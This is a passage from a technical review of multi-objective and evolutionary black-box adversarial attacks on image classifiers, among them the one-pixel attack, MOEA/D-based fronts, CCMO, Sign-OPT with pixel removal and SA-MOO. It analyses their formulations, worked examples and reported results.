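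MOS-Attack returns several perturbations, all within the same size limit, and the attacker needs only one of them to work. To find out how success depends on size, the attacker would have to rerun MOS-Attack at each ε, as with an ordinary norm-limited attack.

### Tracing a front with two limits

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran such a sweep with two measures of size. They fixed the ℓ1 budget and lowered a cap on the change to any one entry through seven values, from 1 to 2/255. After each gradient step, the attack moves to the nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits. Seven runs of 100 steps take 700 gradient steps per image.

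Shirian and colleagues tested three l1 attacks on six ordinary models. In all 18 combinations, some cap of 32/255 or tighter on the change to any entry preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. For one attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 reduced success only from 89.0% to 85.0%. The median of the largest change to any entry fell by 97%, and the perturbation spread over about eight times as many entries. Results were less predictable for adversarially trained models, and on two of them the same attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate only with no cap.

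Clipping a finished perturbation to a size cap worked much less well than rerunning the attack under that cap. At a cap of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded on 92% of images when it respected the cap throughout, but on only 47% when the researchers clipped its uncapped result afterwards. For another attack, the figures were 92% and 4%. Clipping discards any change above the cap, whereas an attack run under the cap can shift that change to other entries.

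The sweep also exposed failures of the optimiser. On an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that meets the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped run must have missed many successful perturbations. In a similar case on the ResNet-50, running both versions five times narrowed the gap from 4 percentage points to 2. An attacker can correct such results without further queries by reusing the perturbations found under tighter caps.

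## The first evolutionary searches for a front of adversarial examples

The best-known early evolutionary attack on a black-box model optimised a single objective under a limit on the perturbation's norm. Multi-objective searches followed a year or two later, and one of them used the same search operator.

### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limits the attack to very few pixels, usually one, and lets each pixel take any colour. Within this l0 limit, the attack maximises the probability of a target class or minimises that of the true class. A candidate has five numbers for each pixel: its two coordinates and its red, green and blue values.

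The search uses differential evolution, which builds each new candidate from three existing ones, a, b and c, picked at random:

child = a + F · (b − c), with F = 0.5.

If a = (10, 12, 200, 50, 90), b = (14, 8, 120, 60, 30) and c = (6, 10, 100, 20, 70), half the difference between b and c is (4, −1, 10, 20, −20), and adding this to a gives the child (14, 11, 210, 70, 70). The steps shrink as the candidates become more alike. (The paper's formula has b + c, apparently a misprint, since that would push the values steadily upwards.) Each child competes only with the candidate at the same position in the population, and the better one survives. Su and colleagues ran 400 candidates for up to 100 generations.

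On the standard CIFAR-10 test images, changing one pixel fooled three networks on 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of correctly classified images. The rates were 63.5% to 72.9% on a noisier version of the test set that included images the networks already misclassified. On that version, the researchers made nine targeted attempts per image and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. Raising the limit to three pixels increased success on one network from 68.7% to 86.5%.

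Random one-pixel changes succeeded on 15.6% to 49.7% of the noisier images, so differential evolution clearly helped. How much it helped is less certain because the paper describes the random baseline both as 100 attempts per image and as 80,000 evaluations.

Successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks changed the altered pixel by an average of 123 to 145 of the 255 intensity levels in each colour channel. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) controlled this distortion through the fitness function, the score that decides which candidates survive. This single score now covered both aims, causing misclassification and keeping the perturbation small. The attack changed five pixels by only about 19 levels per channel.

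### Who was first to search for a front

In November 2018, *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) described an evolutionary multi-objective attack on speech recognition. Its two objectives were the acoustic distance from the original recording and the difference between the transcripts before and after the attack. Suzuki and colleagues later called their work the first attempt to design adversarial examples with evolutionary multi-objective optimisation, which is true of images at most.

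The first two attacks of this kind on images appeared less than two weeks apart. Suzuki and colleagues published theirs at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation, which IEEE lists for 10–13 June 2019. Deng, Zhang and Wang presented *A multi-objective examples generation approach to fool the deep neural networks* (2019) at a conference on 23–25 June. The two groups probably worked independently. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) credits Suzuki and colleagues with first showing that the approach was feasible.

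Deng and colleagues' MOEA-APGA is a targeted black-box attack that treats imperceptibility and the ability to fool the model as separate objectives. They argue against combining the two in a weighted sum because this means solving many optimisation problems, and no choice of weights guarantees the best result on both objectives. Their algorithm evolves a varied set of perturbations, and a filter then selects one. They tested four ways of perturbing the image, all on MNIST.

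The successor, MOEA-APGA II, has a new objective function and new rules for evolving the population. In *An Adversarial Attack Based on Multi-objective Optimization in the Black-Box Scenario*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) report that MOEA-APGA II lowers average distortion without reducing the success rate. They also report that it succeeds more often and with fewer queries than ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

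The speech attack and MOEA-APGA both use the front only to search for a single attack, and neither gives the attacker a front to choose from. When several recordings are equally good by dominance, Khare and colleagues pick one at random, although the candidates on a front can differ greatly in how well they fool the system. MOEA-APGA uses a filter to select its one perturbation. Suzuki and colleagues wanted the whole range of attacks, between those that change a few pixels drastically and those that change every pixel slightly. They explicitly did not promise better attacks than earlier methods, but hoped that this variety would show more about a model's weaknesses.

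### Three formulations

Suzuki and colleagues posed the problem in three ways:

| Trade-off | Objectives to minimise | Constraint in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence against size | probability of the true class; size of δ | probability of the true class below 0.4 |
| Number of pixels against total change | l0; l1 | probability of the true class below 0.2 |
| Robustness to rotation | mean probability of the true class over rotations; its standard deviation; size of δ | probability below 0.1 without rotation; mean below 0.5 |

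The constraints limit confidence in the true class, which is not quite the same as requiring misclassification. With ten classes, a true class at 0.19 could still be the most probable if the others shared the rest evenly. If the true class is at 0.45 and another is at 0.50, the model misclassifies the input, but the 0.2 limit rejects the attack. The front therefore includes only perturbations that meet the chosen confidence limit, and it omits some smaller ones that also fool the model.

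Another difficulty with the l0–l1 version is that the same perturbation often minimises both norms. In the earlier linear example with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and no pixel limits, the perturbation (1.25, 0, 0, 0) has both the smallest l0 and the smallest l1, so the front is a single point. A network's nonlinearity or limited pixel ranges can create a conflict. Pixel ranges do so in the example with one black and three pale pixels, where the one-pixel attack has an l1 size of 1.0 and the three-pixel attack has an l1 size of 0.5. An l2 objective would have conflicted with l0 even in the linear example without pixel limits.

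The third formulation is meant to find attacks that still work when someone rotates the image. Earlier work had minimised only the average probability of the true class across angles, which can hide an angle at which the attack fails. For example, one perturbation might leave the true class at 5% for eight angles and 95% for the ninth, while another leaves it at 15% for all nine. Both average 15%, but the standard deviations are 28 percentage points and zero, so the second perturbation is better if they are equally large.

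But standard deviation also penalises harmless variation. If the second perturbation's probability fell to 0% at one angle, its mean would fall to 13.3% but its standard deviation would rise to 4.7 points. Neither version would dominate the other, even though the improved one is at least as good at every angle. Minimising the highest probability over all angles would avoid this problem.

### How MOEA/D works

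Any multi-objective evolutionary algorithm, including NSGA-II, could search for these fronts. Suzuki and colleagues used MOEA/D, which Zhang and Li introduced in 2007. It splits the problem into many single-objective subproblems, each with its own weights, and solves them together in one run.

Each subproblem scores a perturbation with the Tchebycheff formula, another spelling of the weighted Chebyshev method mentioned earlier:

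g(δ | λ, z) = maxᵢ λᵢ · |fᵢ(δ) − zᵢ|.

Here fᵢ is the i-th objective, the weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and zᵢ is the best value of that objective found so far. The score is the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point z, and lower is better.

On the made-up front from before, with (l0, l2) values (1, 1.0), (2, 0.9) and (3, 0.2), no weighted sum selects the middle point, but this formula can. The ideal point is (1, 0.2). With weights of 0.4 on l0 and 0.6 on l2, the scores are:

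| Point | Weighted shortfall in l0 | Weighted shortfall in l2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.0) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| (2, 0.9) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| (3, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The middle point is the best under this formula. Zhang and Li state that every point on a front is the best for some choice of weights.

Subproblems with similar weights tend to have similar solutions, so MOEA/D lets them share candidates. As Li (2021), in *Decomposition Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, explains, the neighbours of a subproblem are the ones whose weight vectors lie closest to its own. The version that Suzuki and colleagues used works like this:

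1. Give each subproblem a weight vector, its ten nearest neighbours and a starting perturbation. Set z to the best value of each objective in the starting population.
2. Select about a fifth of the subproblems to work on in this generation. They include those that hold the best candidate for each single objective, and tournaments choose the rest.
3. For each selected subproblem, choose where to look for parents: among its neighbours with probability 0.8, and otherwise in the whole population.
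4. Build a child by differential evolution, with the subproblem's own candidate as a and two others from the chosen group as b and c. Each variable takes the new value with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps the value from a. Then mutate some variables at random.
5. Query the model with the child, and update z if the child improves on the best value of any objective.
6. Compare the child with candidates from the chosen group in random order. It replaces the first one it beats.
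7. Return to step 2 until the generation limit.

Step 6 uses the feasibility rule, so a child that violates the limit on the true class's probability can replace only a candidate that violates it by more. When both meet the limit, the child replaces the candidate if its Tchebycheff score is no higher than the candidate's under the weights of the candidate's subproblem. The same child can therefore replace a candidate whose subproblem gives l0 the most weight but fail to replace one whose subproblem favours l1.

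Until some candidates meet the limit, the weights do not affect replacement, and the search is in effect a single-objective attack on the model's confidence. Replacing only one candidate per child helps preserve variety. In Zhang and Li's original algorithm, a child instead replaces every neighbour it beats.

The effect of the weights also depends on the units. A pixel count cannot exceed 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 image, while an l1 size measured in intensity levels can reach many thousands, so l1 determines the score for most evenly spaced weights. Zhang and Li showed that MOEA/D can handle such differences if it rescales the objectives, but Suzuki and colleagues' formula does not rescale them. Li adds that evenly spaced weights produce an evenly spread front only when the front has a suitable shape.

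### Encoding large images

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so using one variable per colour value takes 3,072 variables. For 224 × 224 ImageNet images, Suzuki and colleagues tried two encodings that need fewer variables than one per colour value. The direct encoding adds a single brightness change to each block of 3 × 3 pixels, which takes 5,625 variables.

The other encoding uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes a block of pixels as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. The attack changes the strengths of these waves and then converts the block back into pixels. Each candidate contains a small library of change patterns, which are lists of amounts to add to the wave strengths. It also contains a number for every block, which selects a change pattern or leaves the block alone.

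The reported totals fit blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The image then has 784 blocks, each with one selection number, and each pattern has 64 values. This gives 784 + 64 = 848 variables for one pattern, 1,104 for five and 1,424 for ten.

The encoding is unsuitable for sparse attacks, which minimise l0, because changing a single wave usually alters most of the pixels in a block. Suzuki and colleagues used it only to trade confidence against the root mean square difference between the original and attacked images, which is the l2 size divided by the square root of the number of entries. Even for an unperturbed image, this difference was slightly above zero, because converting the image to waves and back introduces small errors.

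### The l0–l1 front on CIFAR-10

The first experiment attacked one picture of a frog, which a small network classified correctly with 99.28% confidence. The search used a population of 500, ran for 1,000 generations and returned a front of perturbations that altered between 15 and more than 400 pixels. Suzuki and colleagues show three of these perturbations, all of which made the network classify the frog as a deer, with confidence between 41.8% and 50.3%.

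Some of that range was already present in the initial population, which the researchers divided into eight groups that traded the number of pixels changed against the strength of the change. The groups' limits ran from 0.5% of pixels changed by up to 200 levels to 95% of pixels changed by up to 16 levels. Without a run that omits this seeding, we can't tell how much of the front the search would have found by itself.

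The seeding may have been necessary because differential evolution is poor at removing pixels from a perturbation. An entry that is zero in all three parents stays zero unless mutation changes it. If an entry is nonzero in the first parent, it becomes zero only if the difference between the other two cancels it exactly. A child therefore usually has at least as many nonzero entries as its first parent. The sparsest group started with at most five pixels, and solutions with 15 pixels may have grown from there. The lower end of the front could therefore be well above the true minimum number of pixels.

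The upper end is hard to interpret too. A perturbation of 400 pixels belongs on the front only if every perturbation with fewer pixels has a larger l1 size. This may be true of the network, or the search may have missed sparser perturbations that dominate the 400-pixel one. Running the elastic-net attack on the same picture would have given an independent value for the smallest l1 size.

### Rotation and larger images

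The second experiment attacked the same frog image under rotations of up to 60 degrees and ran for 2,000 generations. Suzuki and colleagues picked one perturbation from the front and reported its results at nine angles. The probability of "frog" was never above 5.9%, and the network classified the image as a cat, truck, bird or deer depending on the angle. It already misclassified the unperturbed image as a cat at two of the nine angles.

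The average probability of "frog" over the nine angles was 2.4%, so the probability at any single angle could not have been above 21.4%. That left little variation to reduce by minimising the standard deviation. An attack that minimised only the mean might have done as well, but the researchers did not run one. In *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, Ishida and Ono (2020) later applied the same idea to sound, looking for perturbations that work without precise timing.

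For ImageNet pictures, the researchers attacked VGG16, a widely used image classifier. They counted labels for similar objects as correct, so changing the label from "tabby" to "tiger cat" was not a success. On one picture of a cat, the search found adversarial images with both encodings. With the cosine-transform version and ten patterns, VGG16 classified the picture as "coyote" with 35.2% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues considered some of this version's changes less conspicuous, but they support this with example pictures rather than measurements of perturbation size at equal confidence.

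They then used the cosine transform on five more pictures:

| Original label | Label after the attack | Confidence in the new label |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | aircraft carrier | 94.9% |
| Tiger cat | leopard | 31.3% |
| Electric guitar | eft (a young newt) | 19.7% |
| Plastic bag | sock | 22.5% |
| Promontory | alp | 17.8% |

The new label usually has low confidence because the objective only lowers the probability of the original class and closely related classes, without favouring any particular alternative.

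### Seven images and no rival attack

The four experiments used seven images in total. They show that a black-box search can find a range of adversarial perturbations in a single run, even with thousands of variables, but they cannot establish a success rate. Even if the seven images had been a random sample, seven successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 65%.

The experiments also do not show whether the fronts are any good, because they compare only the two encodings. A random search with the same number of queries would have been a useful baseline, given how often random changes succeeded in the one-pixel study. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may not be globally optimal and present the results as evidence of the method's potential. *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) later compared its attack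 with several others on 1,000 images per model.

The paper gives no query counts, but its settings allow an estimate. Evaluating all 500 candidates in each of 1,000 generations would take 500,000 queries for the frog. Step 2 selects only about a fifth of the subproblems, so the actual number was probably nearer 100,000. The rotation experiment ran for twice as many generations and had to query the model at every angle. If it used the nine reported angles throughout, it would have needed roughly 1.8 million queries.

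The one-pixel attack averaged between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on its CIFAR-10 networks. An attacker with 100,000 queries could therefore run a similar constrained attack about five to eight times, each with a different pixel limit. These runs would give fewer points than a population of 500, and each would also need some control over l1. But the attacker could devote each run to a single pixel count and skip limits of no practical interest.

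*Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks* notes that the method of Suzuki and colleagues works on small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, but performs worse on larger images, which have more variables. *An efficient general black-box adversarial attack approach based on multi-objective optimization* (2021) also criticises multi-objective evolutionary attacks in general for wasting more queries on large colour images. Its own attack changes blocks of pixels together to shrink the search space.

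## Minimising l0 and l2 together while requiring misclassification

Suzuki and colleagues traded the pixel count against the l1 norm, but the same perturbation often minimises both. The pixel count and the l2 norm conflict more reliably. Tian, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible and Sparse Adversarial Attacks via a Dual-Population-Based Constrained Evolutionary Algorithm*, use these two as objectives and make misclassification a constraint:

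minimise ‖δ‖₀ and ‖δ‖₂
subject to the model misclassifying x + δ, and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The two norms conflict because an attacker who changes fewer pixels must change each one more. Suppose every pixel has a weight of 1 in a linear model and the attacker must shift the score by 2. If the attacker changes 16 pixels equally, each changes by 0.125 and the l2 size is 0.5. With 4 pixels, each changes by 0.5 and the l2 size is 1.0. The smallest possible l2 size for k pixels is 2/√k, so changing a quarter as many pixels doubles it.

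Without the misclassification constraint, the two objectives would not conflict, because the unchanged image has zero perturbation, which minimises both norms. This is unusual for a constrained problem and matters for the algorithm.

The paper's abstract describes two populations, one that searches for successful attacks and one that minimises both norms. It reports high success rates, low "attack costs" and a better balance between l0 and l2 than earlier methods, but gives no figures. "Attack cost" here seems to mean the number of changed pixels rather than the number of queries. The abstract also doesn't explain how the populations interact. However, three of the paper's six authors had already helped to develop CCMO, a general algorithm of this kind designed for problems where few candidates meet the constraints (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Coevolutionary Framework for Constrained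 Multiobjective Optimization Problems*).

### How a search that puts success first gets stuck

The feasibility rule ranks every successful attack above every failed one. Although failed attacks are useless to the attacker, some help the search find better ones.

In the earlier linear example with weights (4, 2, 2, 1), the best four-entry attack is (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with an l2 size of 1.0. If a search sets the last entry to zero to get down to three, the shift falls from the required 5 to 4.8 and the attack fails. The feasibility rule then ranks it below every successful candidate, and the search soon drops it. Enlarging the other entries first doesn't help, because a perturbation such as (0.84, 0.42, 0.42, 0.2) still changes four entries and has a larger l2 size, 1.048, so the original dominates it. The search has to zero the last entry and enlarge the others in the same step, or keep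 a failed attack for a while.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Detection Region Method-Based Evolutionary Algorithm for Binary Constrained Multiobjective Optimization*, explain that in constrained optimisation generally, if selection favours feasible candidates too strongly, the population can get trapped in one feasible region and never reach a better one. Discarding infeasible candidates altogether is worse, because if the whole population is infeasible, there is nothing left to select from.

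### Two populations that share their offspring

CCMO evolves a main population on the original problem and a second one on an easier "helper" problem. In the usual version, the helper problem is the original without its constraints. Ma (2023), in *CCMO*, a Python implementation of the algorithm, uses these steps:

1. Create two random populations of N candidates.
2. In each population, pick parents by comparing random pairs, then recombine and mutate them to make N offspring.
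3. Evaluate all 2N offspring.
4. Add all 2N offspring to both populations, so that each has 3N candidates.
5. Cut the main population back to N, with constraint violations counting against a candidate. Cut the helper population back to N as if every candidate met the constraints.
6. Return to step 2 until the generation limit. Then collect the feasible candidates from both populations and remove any that another dominates.

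Parents from different populations never mate, and the only exchange between populations is in step 4. Huang and colleagues describe this as much weaker cooperation than in other coevolutionary methods.

In the linear example, the helper population keeps the failed perturbation (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0). It changes three entries and has an l2 size of 0.980, so it dominates the successful four-entry attack when misclassification is ignored. Suppose a later mutation raises its first entry to 0.85, which brings the shift to 5 and the l2 size to 1.021. The helper population discards this offspring because it is larger than its parent, but the main population also receives it and keeps it as a new three-entry attack.

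A helper population that ignored misclassification completely would produce useful offspring while its perturbations shrank past the decision boundary, but would then drift towards zero and contribute only tiny, failed perturbations. This would happen because the only best unconstrained solution in an attack is the unchanged image, whereas on many benchmark problems the best unconstrained solutions lie near the best constrained ones, or at least in a useful direction. The attack would need to slow this drift or use a less extreme helper problem, such as one that allows the correct class a small remaining lead.

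The helper population also doubles the number of model queries per generation, because checking for misclassification takes one query for each offspring. Computing the two norms doesn't require the model. The example run in Ma's code has 100 candidates per population and 500 generations, which would mean about 100,000 queries per image. A fair test would give a single population the same total number of queries.

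Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested CCMO on 47 benchmark problems and a vehicle-routing problem, and found it highly competitive. That supports the general idea, but two years later Zhang, Tian and colleagues wrote in *Design and analysis of helper-problem-assisted evolutionary algorithm for constrained multiobjective optimization* (2023) that nobody had yet systematically studied when helper problems work.

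### When the model returns only a label

When an attacker sees only the predicted label, the feasibility rule cannot rank failed attacks. In *Do We Really Need to Use Constraint Violation*, Li, Li and Li (2022) tested how much this kind of information matters by replacing the degree of constraint violation with a yes-or-no value in four evolutionary algorithms. They ran each experiment 31 times, using 35 engineering problems and 10 synthetic problems, each of the synthetic ones with several different numbers of objectives.

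For every algorithm, most comparisons showed no significant difference, but the exceptions are more relevant to attacks. On a power-electronics problem with a very narrow feasible region, NSGA-II without the degree of violation ended far from the front. On another problem, the same version could be drawn into an infeasible region whose objective values dominated those of the feasible region. Adversarial attacks always have such a region, because shrinking any successful perturbation far enough produces one that no longer causes misclassification but has a smaller l2 norm and no larger l0.

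One of the four algorithms, C-TAEA, keeps a second population of candidates, which it selects without considering the degree of violation. On the synthetic problems, using the yes-or-no value made no significant difference to its results in 117 of 120 comparisons. This is indirect evidence that a second population could help in label-only attacks, though none of the test problems involved a classifier.

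Huang and colleagues propose another remedy, an algorithm that temporarily treats an infeasible candidate as feasible if its objective values lie within a certain distance of a reference point. It places these points using feasible candidates already found, and the distance shrinks during the run. Applied to an attack, with the norms rescaled to comparable units, this could retain perturbations that fail to cause misclassification but are about as large as one known to succeed, and gradually exclude the unchanged image. The more common method of relaxing the constraint by degrees cannot work here, because a yes-or-no constraint gives no measure of how close a candidate is to satisfying it.

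### Starting candidates and operators

Tian and colleagues' attack also has its own initialisation strategy and two custom genetic operators, which speed up convergence, according to the abstract. Ma's general-purpose code shows why a sparse attack needs them.

The code starts by drawing every variable at random. If each variable were the change to one colour value, every initial candidate would change the whole image. A sparse start risks having no successful candidate. If the search then saw only labels and ranked failures by size, it would move directly towards the unchanged image. The initial candidates therefore need to include some successful attacks without changing too many pixels. Huang and colleagues note that suitable initialisation can provide feasible candidates, but that as soon as the search has some, it again favours them too strongly.

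Recombination is also a problem because the code blends the parents' values, and blending, like differential evolution, rarely returns a nonzero entry to zero. If two parents each change 20 different entries, with no overlap, both children change 40. Mutation alters one variable per child on average. When a perturbation changes 30 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, about 99% of these mutations hit an unchanged value and add another change. An operator for sparse attacks needs a way to set entries back to exactly zero, and it should preferably choose which pixels to change separately from how much to change them.

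### Minimising l2 first, then removing entries

Zhou and colleagues' distortion-efficient attack handles the norms one after the other and needs only the model's predicted labels. It starts with Sign-OPT, an existing attack that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. Sign-OPT tilts the current direction slightly at random and uses one query to test whether an image at the same distance along the new direction is misclassified. If it is, the boundary is closer that way. Sign-OPT combines many such tests to estimate how to improve the direction.

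The second stage looks for entries of the perturbation that the attack does not need. Each trial sets a random group of entries to zero and queries the model. The entries in the group gain points if the attack still succeeds and lose points if it fails, by an amount that depends on the l2 norm of the removed entries. A binary search then finds how many of the highest-scoring entries can be set to zero with the attack still succeeding. The remaining entries keep their values.

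Entries can be removed only if the first stage leaves some slack. In the linear example, the best l2 attack, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), lies exactly on the boundary, so removing any entry makes it fail. Suppose instead that the first stage stops at a perturbation 10% too large, (0.88, 0.44, 0.44, 0.22). Its shift is 5.5 and only 5 is needed, so the last entry can be removed, but no other. The resulting attack changes three entries and has an l2 size of 1.078. This is smaller than the starting perturbation in both norms, but its l2 size is still above 1.021, the minimum for an attack that changes three entries.

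If this explanation is right, a better first stage should leave less to remove. Zhou and colleagues found exactly that. These are their results for untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset:

| Dataset | Queries | Median l2, Sign-OPT alone | Median l2, both stages | Share of image left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 46.9% |
| MNIST | 14,000 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 30.3% |
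| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 7.5% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 5.71 | 4.76 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | 160,000 | 1.21 | 0.32 | 10.2% |

With 12,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the attack changed 92.5% of the image, so it is sparse only compared with attacks that change the whole image. Its l2 size was also slightly larger than Sign-OPT's. Targeted attacks left 8.5% of the image unchanged on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 queries and 1.8% on ImageNet with 10,000.

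The last row of the table is hard to explain by removal alone. If the first stage had reached an l2 size of about 1.21, the removed tenth of the entries would have had to contain roughly 93% of the squared size to bring l2 down to 0.32. An attack that has used over 100,000 queries to reduce l2 should not leave that much of the squared size in useless entries. The two medians come from separate runs, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

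Zhou and colleagues also varied how they divided 4,000 queries between the stages. Giving more queries to Sign-OPT, the first stage, raised the l0 size of the final attack, meaning that it changed more of the image. The l2 size fell until Sign-OPT had about 3,000 queries and then rose again. Changing the division therefore gives crude control over the trade-off between l0 and l2, but only up to about 3,000 queries, since both get worse beyond that. They settled on three quarters of the budget for Sign-OPT, which gave the smallest l2.

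A third stage might improve the attack. After removing entries, the attacker could use a short binary search to shrink the remaining perturbation until it only just causes misclassification. In the linear example, this reduces the three-entry attack's size from 1.078 to 1.021, the smallest possible with three entries.

### How the order determines the result

Attackers with very few queries often limit l0 instead, choosing a small, fixed number of pixels and letting each take any colour, as the one-pixel attack does. Williams and Li object that these unlimited changes can visibly distort the image. A constrained two-objective search can add the pixel count as a second objective, so that the attack further reduces the number of pixels below the fixed limit. But this moves the attack further towards the sparse end of the l0–l2 front, and the remaining changes can still be large unless l2 is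 also an objective or has a limit.

For the linear classifier without pixel limits, the different orders lead to these results:

| Order | Result as (l0, l2) |
|---|---|
| Minimise l2, then remove entries and leave the rest alone | (4, 1.0) |
| The same, but with a first stage that ends 10% too large | (3, 1.078) |
| Minimise l0, then l2 for that number of entries | (1, 1.25) |
| Minimise l2, then repeatedly remove an entry and minimise l2 again | (4, 1.0), (3, 1.021), (2, 1.118), (1, 1.25) |
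| Minimise both together | the same four points, if the search finds them |

When an attack minimises one norm and then the other, the result depends largely on which comes first, because the second stage starts from a perturbation chosen without regard to the second norm. Readjusting the remaining entries after each removal avoids this, and Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack does so using gradients. On a real network, the order of removal can still result in a poor set of pixels. A population-based search might avoid this by keeping several sets at once.

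A label-only attacker could imitate the readjustment by running Sign-OPT on smaller and smaller sets of pixels. CCMO's example run used roughly 100,000 queries, enough for eight Sign-OPT runs of 12,000 queries each, which would give up to eight points on the front. Tian and colleagues' claim of a better balance would be most convincing if CCMO beat a series like this. Beating attacks that each minimise a single norm is a weaker result, because an attack that changes some number of pixels between 20 and 2,000 can look more balanced than the attacks at either extreme without dominating them.

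## SA-MOO, a sparse attack that ranks success before size

Williams and Li also want an attack that changes few pixels and has a small l2 size, but they allow it far fewer queries (1,000 for a CIFAR-10 image and 5,000 for an ImageNet image). Their black-box attack, SA-MOO, receives the model's score for every class as well as the predicted label, so it can measure how close a failed attempt came to causing a misclassification. SA-MOO solves a problem with a single objective and a constraint, although they present it as a multi-objective method.

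### From three objectives to two

The full problem has three objectives and a limit of k pixels:

minimise L(x + δ), ‖δ‖₂ and ‖δ‖₀
subject to ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

In an untargeted attack, the loss L is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative loss means that the model misclassifies the input. In a targeted attack, L is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability. This loss is never negative, and its value alone does not show whether the attack has succeeded, so SA-MOO checks for success separately. For example, an attack that gives the target class a probability of 30% (a loss of 1.20) succeeds if every other class has a lower probability, but one that gives it 40% (a loss of 0.92) fails if another class has 50%.

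Williams and Li then allow each colour channel to change by only −1, 0 or 1. After clipping, a change of 1 or −1 sets the channel to its maximum or minimum. The extreme values come from *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a random search that changes a fixed number of pixels. Williams and Li add the 0 so that the attack can leave a channel unchanged. They argue that l0 and l2 now shrink together, so they drop l0 from the objectives.

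This removes most of the conflict between the two norms. In the earlier linear example with weights (4, 2, 2, 1), the attacker must shift the score by slightly more than 5. With changes of −1, 0 and 1, the best attack is (1, 1, 0, 0), which shifts the score by 6. No successful attack changes fewer entries or has a smaller l2 size, so the front shrinks from four points to one, at (2, 1.414). If the attacker could choose any values, changing the same two entries would need an l2 size of only 1.118, and changing all four would need only 1.0.

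Each pixel in that example has only one channel. In a colour image, the squared l2 size counts changed channels, and a pixel has three of them:

| Attack | Pixels changed | Channels changed | l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, all three channels | 1 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Three pixels, one channel each | 3 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Two pixels, one channel each | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

An attack that minimises l2 ranks the first two rows equally, and ranks the third above the first even though the third changes twice as many pixels.

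Clipping further weakens the relationship between the norms. A channel that rises from 0.9 to 1 changes by only 0.1, while a channel at 0.5 changes by 0.5 if it moves to 0 or 1. If the attack measures l2 after clipping, it will favour channels already close to an extreme, and l2 can fall while the number of changed pixels stays the same.

### Two candidates and a mutation operator

A candidate in SA-MOO is a list of k pixel positions, with a change for each colour channel at each position. Williams and Li set k to 24 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet. The search works like this:

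1. Create two candidates with random positions. Each channel draws a change of 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise −1 or 1.
2. Crossover: make a child from each candidate by replacing up to a tenth of its positions with positions from the other candidate, along with their colour changes.
3. Mutation: in each child, replace some positions with new random ones and draw new colour changes for them.
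4. Query the model with both children.
5. Rank the two parents and two children, and keep the best two.
6. Return to step 2 until the queries run out.

If one candidate changes pixels 3, 8 and 20 and the other changes 8, 11 and 40, crossover might replace pixel 20 in the first with pixel 11 from the second. Each round takes two queries, so a budget of 1,000 allows about 500 rounds.

Crossover made almost no difference. With or without it, SA-MOO succeeded in 84.4% of untargeted and 44.2% of targeted attacks on one CIFAR-10 model, and the average number of changed pixels differed by at most 0.02. Williams and Li explain that candidates soon become so alike that crossover has little effect. The mutation rate mattered much more. Williams and Li chose 0.2 for targeted attacks and 0.4 for untargeted ones after finding that the search was more reliable if the number of replaced positions shrank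 during the run.

Neither operator shortens the list of positions, so a pixel drops out of the perturbation only if all three of its channels draw 0, which has probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. (A channel already at its maximum also stays unchanged if it draws 1.) Random candidates with 24 positions therefore change about 23.4 pixels on average. A new position is seven times more likely to have exactly one changed channel than none, so selection for a small l2 mostly reduces the number of changed channels per pixel, and the pixel count falls slowly.

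### The dominance rule

Step 5 uses non-dominated sorting from NSGA-II, but replaces ordinary dominance with the feasibility rule. Successful attacks come first, ranked by l2 size, and failures follow, ranked by loss. Here is how this modified rule ranks four candidates in an untargeted attack:

| Candidate | Loss | Size | Outcome | Place under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 20 | success | 2nd |
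| B | −0.1 | 12 | success | 1st |
| C | 0.3 | 5 | failure | 3rd |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | failure | 4th |

Ordinary dominance cannot rank these candidates, because every one with a lower loss is also larger. The modified rule ranks B above A because both succeed and B is smaller, even though A makes the model more confident in the wrong class. Among the failures, C ranks above D because it is closer to success, even though it is five times as large.

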